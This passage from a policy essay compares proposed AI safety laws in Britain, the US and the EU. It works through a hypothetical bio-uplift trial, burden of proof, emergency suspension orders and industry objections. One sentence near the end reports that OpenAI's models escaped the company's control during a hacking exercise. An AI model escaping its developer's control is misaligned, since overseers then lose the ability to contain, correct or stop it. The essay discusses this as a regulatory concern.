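The government would set minimum standards for these frameworks and revise them on a fixed cycle. A revision could change the technical requirements but could not reduce the margin of safety. Government examiners would check both whether a developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Accredited private firms might later help check compliance, but the government would always keep the job of judging the frameworks themselves. The system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

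ARI campaigns for this kind of law and would bear none of the compliance costs. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026) and allies such as Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute asked that the government, not companies, set the standards. ARI claims that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. That is fair for the American states, but not for the EU, where Article 55 requires developers to mitigate systemic risks.

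None of the three American designs is likely to become law soon. Reuters reported in September that President Trump considered existing powers adequate, which suggested he would not sign a bill with new AI rules.

### An uncertain test result

Suppose a developer already uses a model internally and plans to release it in four weeks. The developer asks 40 people with no training in biology to each write a plan for making a known pathogen. Half of them use the model, and the other half use only a search engine. Biologists judge that six of the 20 people who used the model wrote a workable plan, compared with two of the 20 who used the search engine.

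The model seems to have tripled the success rate. But if it gave no help, a gap this large in its favour would still occur by chance about 12% of the time. The developer's biologists want to wait, while its managers think the result is a fluke.

Under the British committee's proposals, the developer would have to act first by supporting its claim that the model was safe. This trial could hardly support that claim. Independent evaluators would examine the model, and the regulator could delay the release until they had finished. The committee also wants to require developers to report near misses, but the bill would have to say whether a worrying test counts as one and how soon the developer must report it.

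Under Anthropic's draft, the developer would also have to test the model and publish a report on it. An outside evaluator who saw the result would have to decide whether it showed an "imminent" risk and, if so, tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Officials would then need to persuade a judge. A successful attack with a pathogen could easily hurt more than 50 people, so their main difficulty would be showing that such an attack was foreseeable in the near term. The developer could answer that the test result might mean nothing. The model could probably go on sale on time unless the company's own safety plan required a delay.

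Under the Schatz–Warner bill, the developer would have to share the model with the government before releasing it, so officials could test it themselves. If the final law used the 21-day period from Warner's earlier bill, the developer would have a week to hand the model over without delaying the release. Three weeks might be enough for a larger trial if the government already had the biologists and a secure place to work. The board would then compare the result with its standards. If the board had not yet written a standard on biological weapons, officials might know more than before but still have no clear rule to apply. A duty tied to public release would also not cover the company's internal use of the model.

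If the result met a threshold in the developer's framework, ARI's blueprint would require the developer to respond as the framework specified. The biologists and managers might still disagree about whether the model's filters were strong enough. ARI proposes halting further development or deployment until someone resolves such a dispute, so the release would probably wait.

If the federal standards had failed to anticipate the danger, a senior official could issue an emergency order with immediate effect. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it. If it had, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case, but only for a fixed period. The court would need "substantial evidence" of present or imminent severe harm, and a 40-person trial with a 12% chance of a false alarm might not be enough.

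Better evidence would take longer to collect. If a trial with 100 people in each group reproduced these success rates, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. But nobody could recruit 200 people, supervise them and judge their plans in 72 hours. Lawyers could prepare a petition in that time, but the fixed period that follows would have to be long enough for biologists to repeat the experiment.

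The outcome in this example depends mostly on who bears the burden of proof. The trial is too weak to prove that the model is dangerous, but too worrying to support a claim that it is safe. The British committee would put the burden on the developer, as would ARI outside emergencies. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to prove its case before anyone could block the release. The EU's Code of Practice also makes the developer show that the risk is acceptable, but lets the developer make the first judgment about whether it is.

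The choice matters most when a company cannot undo a release. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can withdraw it after a mistaken release, and a mistaken four-week delay costs some revenue. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy. The British committee identifies such releases as a separate weakness in the law, and there is a good case for demanding stronger evidence of safety before a developer publishes weights.

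### Objections and replies

Technology companies object that a combined law makes them pay both for the paperwork and for meeting the limits. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, an industry group, criticised the House draft's "aggressive auditing regime" in a statement that ArcaMax published. Hedger also warned that the draft's data-sharing requirements could expose trade secrets.

Much of the same work can satisfy both parts of such a law. The 40-person trial, for instance, would be evidence of whether the developer had looked for risks and whether the model had crossed a limit. Having to satisfy many governments at once may be a greater burden on companies. Computer Weekly reports that Ginny Badanes of Microsoft complained to members of Parliament about fragmented AI rules. ARI would let a company satisfy a state requirement by obeying a federal one, but only if the federal rule covered the same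 conduct and protected people at least as well. The concern about secrets is harder to answer, because requiring every developer to send its weights to a government agency would give thieves a second place to steal them from.

Another worry is that the duties will in effect replace the bans. The EU's image ban partly became a duty when lawmakers exempted general-purpose tools that have reasonable safeguards. In ARI's design, the developer writes the framework that sets the conditions for stopping, and could choose conditions that would almost never be met. ARI relies on government examiners to reject such a framework, so the outcome again depends on whether the government has enough good examiners.

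Lawmakers can also set some bans separately from the duties. Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed this in September 2026, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Its proposal would require everyone in the AI supply chain to check for unacceptable risks to human rights, and would separately ban a few uses, such as subliminal techniques.

A separate ban still needs a workable definition. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar plan a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). One of their definitions covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance". Some existing models do so on many tasks, so the lawmakers would have to specify which tasks count and how many a system must master.

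The most serious objection is that the government would have powers it could almost never use. Baker Botts observes that none of the incidents that leading AI companies recently disclosed caused a billion dollars of damage or widespread deaths. Anthropic's threshold requires only that such harm be foreseeable, so these incidents don't show that it is too high. But the government probably could not have met that test in July. OpenAI's models escaped the company's control, but few judges would have predicted a billion dollars of damage from a hacking exercise.

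The words "near-term" and "imminent" may cause more trouble than the number of casualties. A terrorist might need a year to turn a model's advice into a weapon, and by then the model could have been on sale for months. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan House bill described by WLRN, has the same problem. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development work only if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

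Supporters of a high threshold can argue that, without one, officials block models on unclear grounds. ARI, which wants strong powers, complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria. In the Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), senators make a similar complaint about the standards for judging whether a model threatens national security. An official who can stop a model without giving reasons could use that power to punish a company or help its rival, and a published test and an independent judge make such abuse harder.

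Lawmakers could keep those protections and still make the power usable by requiring more evidence for longer stops. For example, a credible warning might justify a two-week delay, while a ban of several months would require a second trial with a clearer result. ARI's 72-hour order partly does this, but it requires substantial evidence very soon after an official's decision.

Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would reduce the need for emergency powers. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that independent auditors would verify that a developer met federal safeguards before it released a model. Because the developer would have to pass the audit first, the government would not have to prove that disaster was near. This would work only if the auditors were competent and quick, and if the law also covered models that a company never releases.

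The power to suspend a model also depends on someone being willing to use it. Under Anthropic's draft, if the commerce secretary chose not to go to court, no other federal agency could suspend the model. In September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to WSOC-TV. A commerce secretary who agreed with him might never ask a judge for an order, whatever the evaluators reported.
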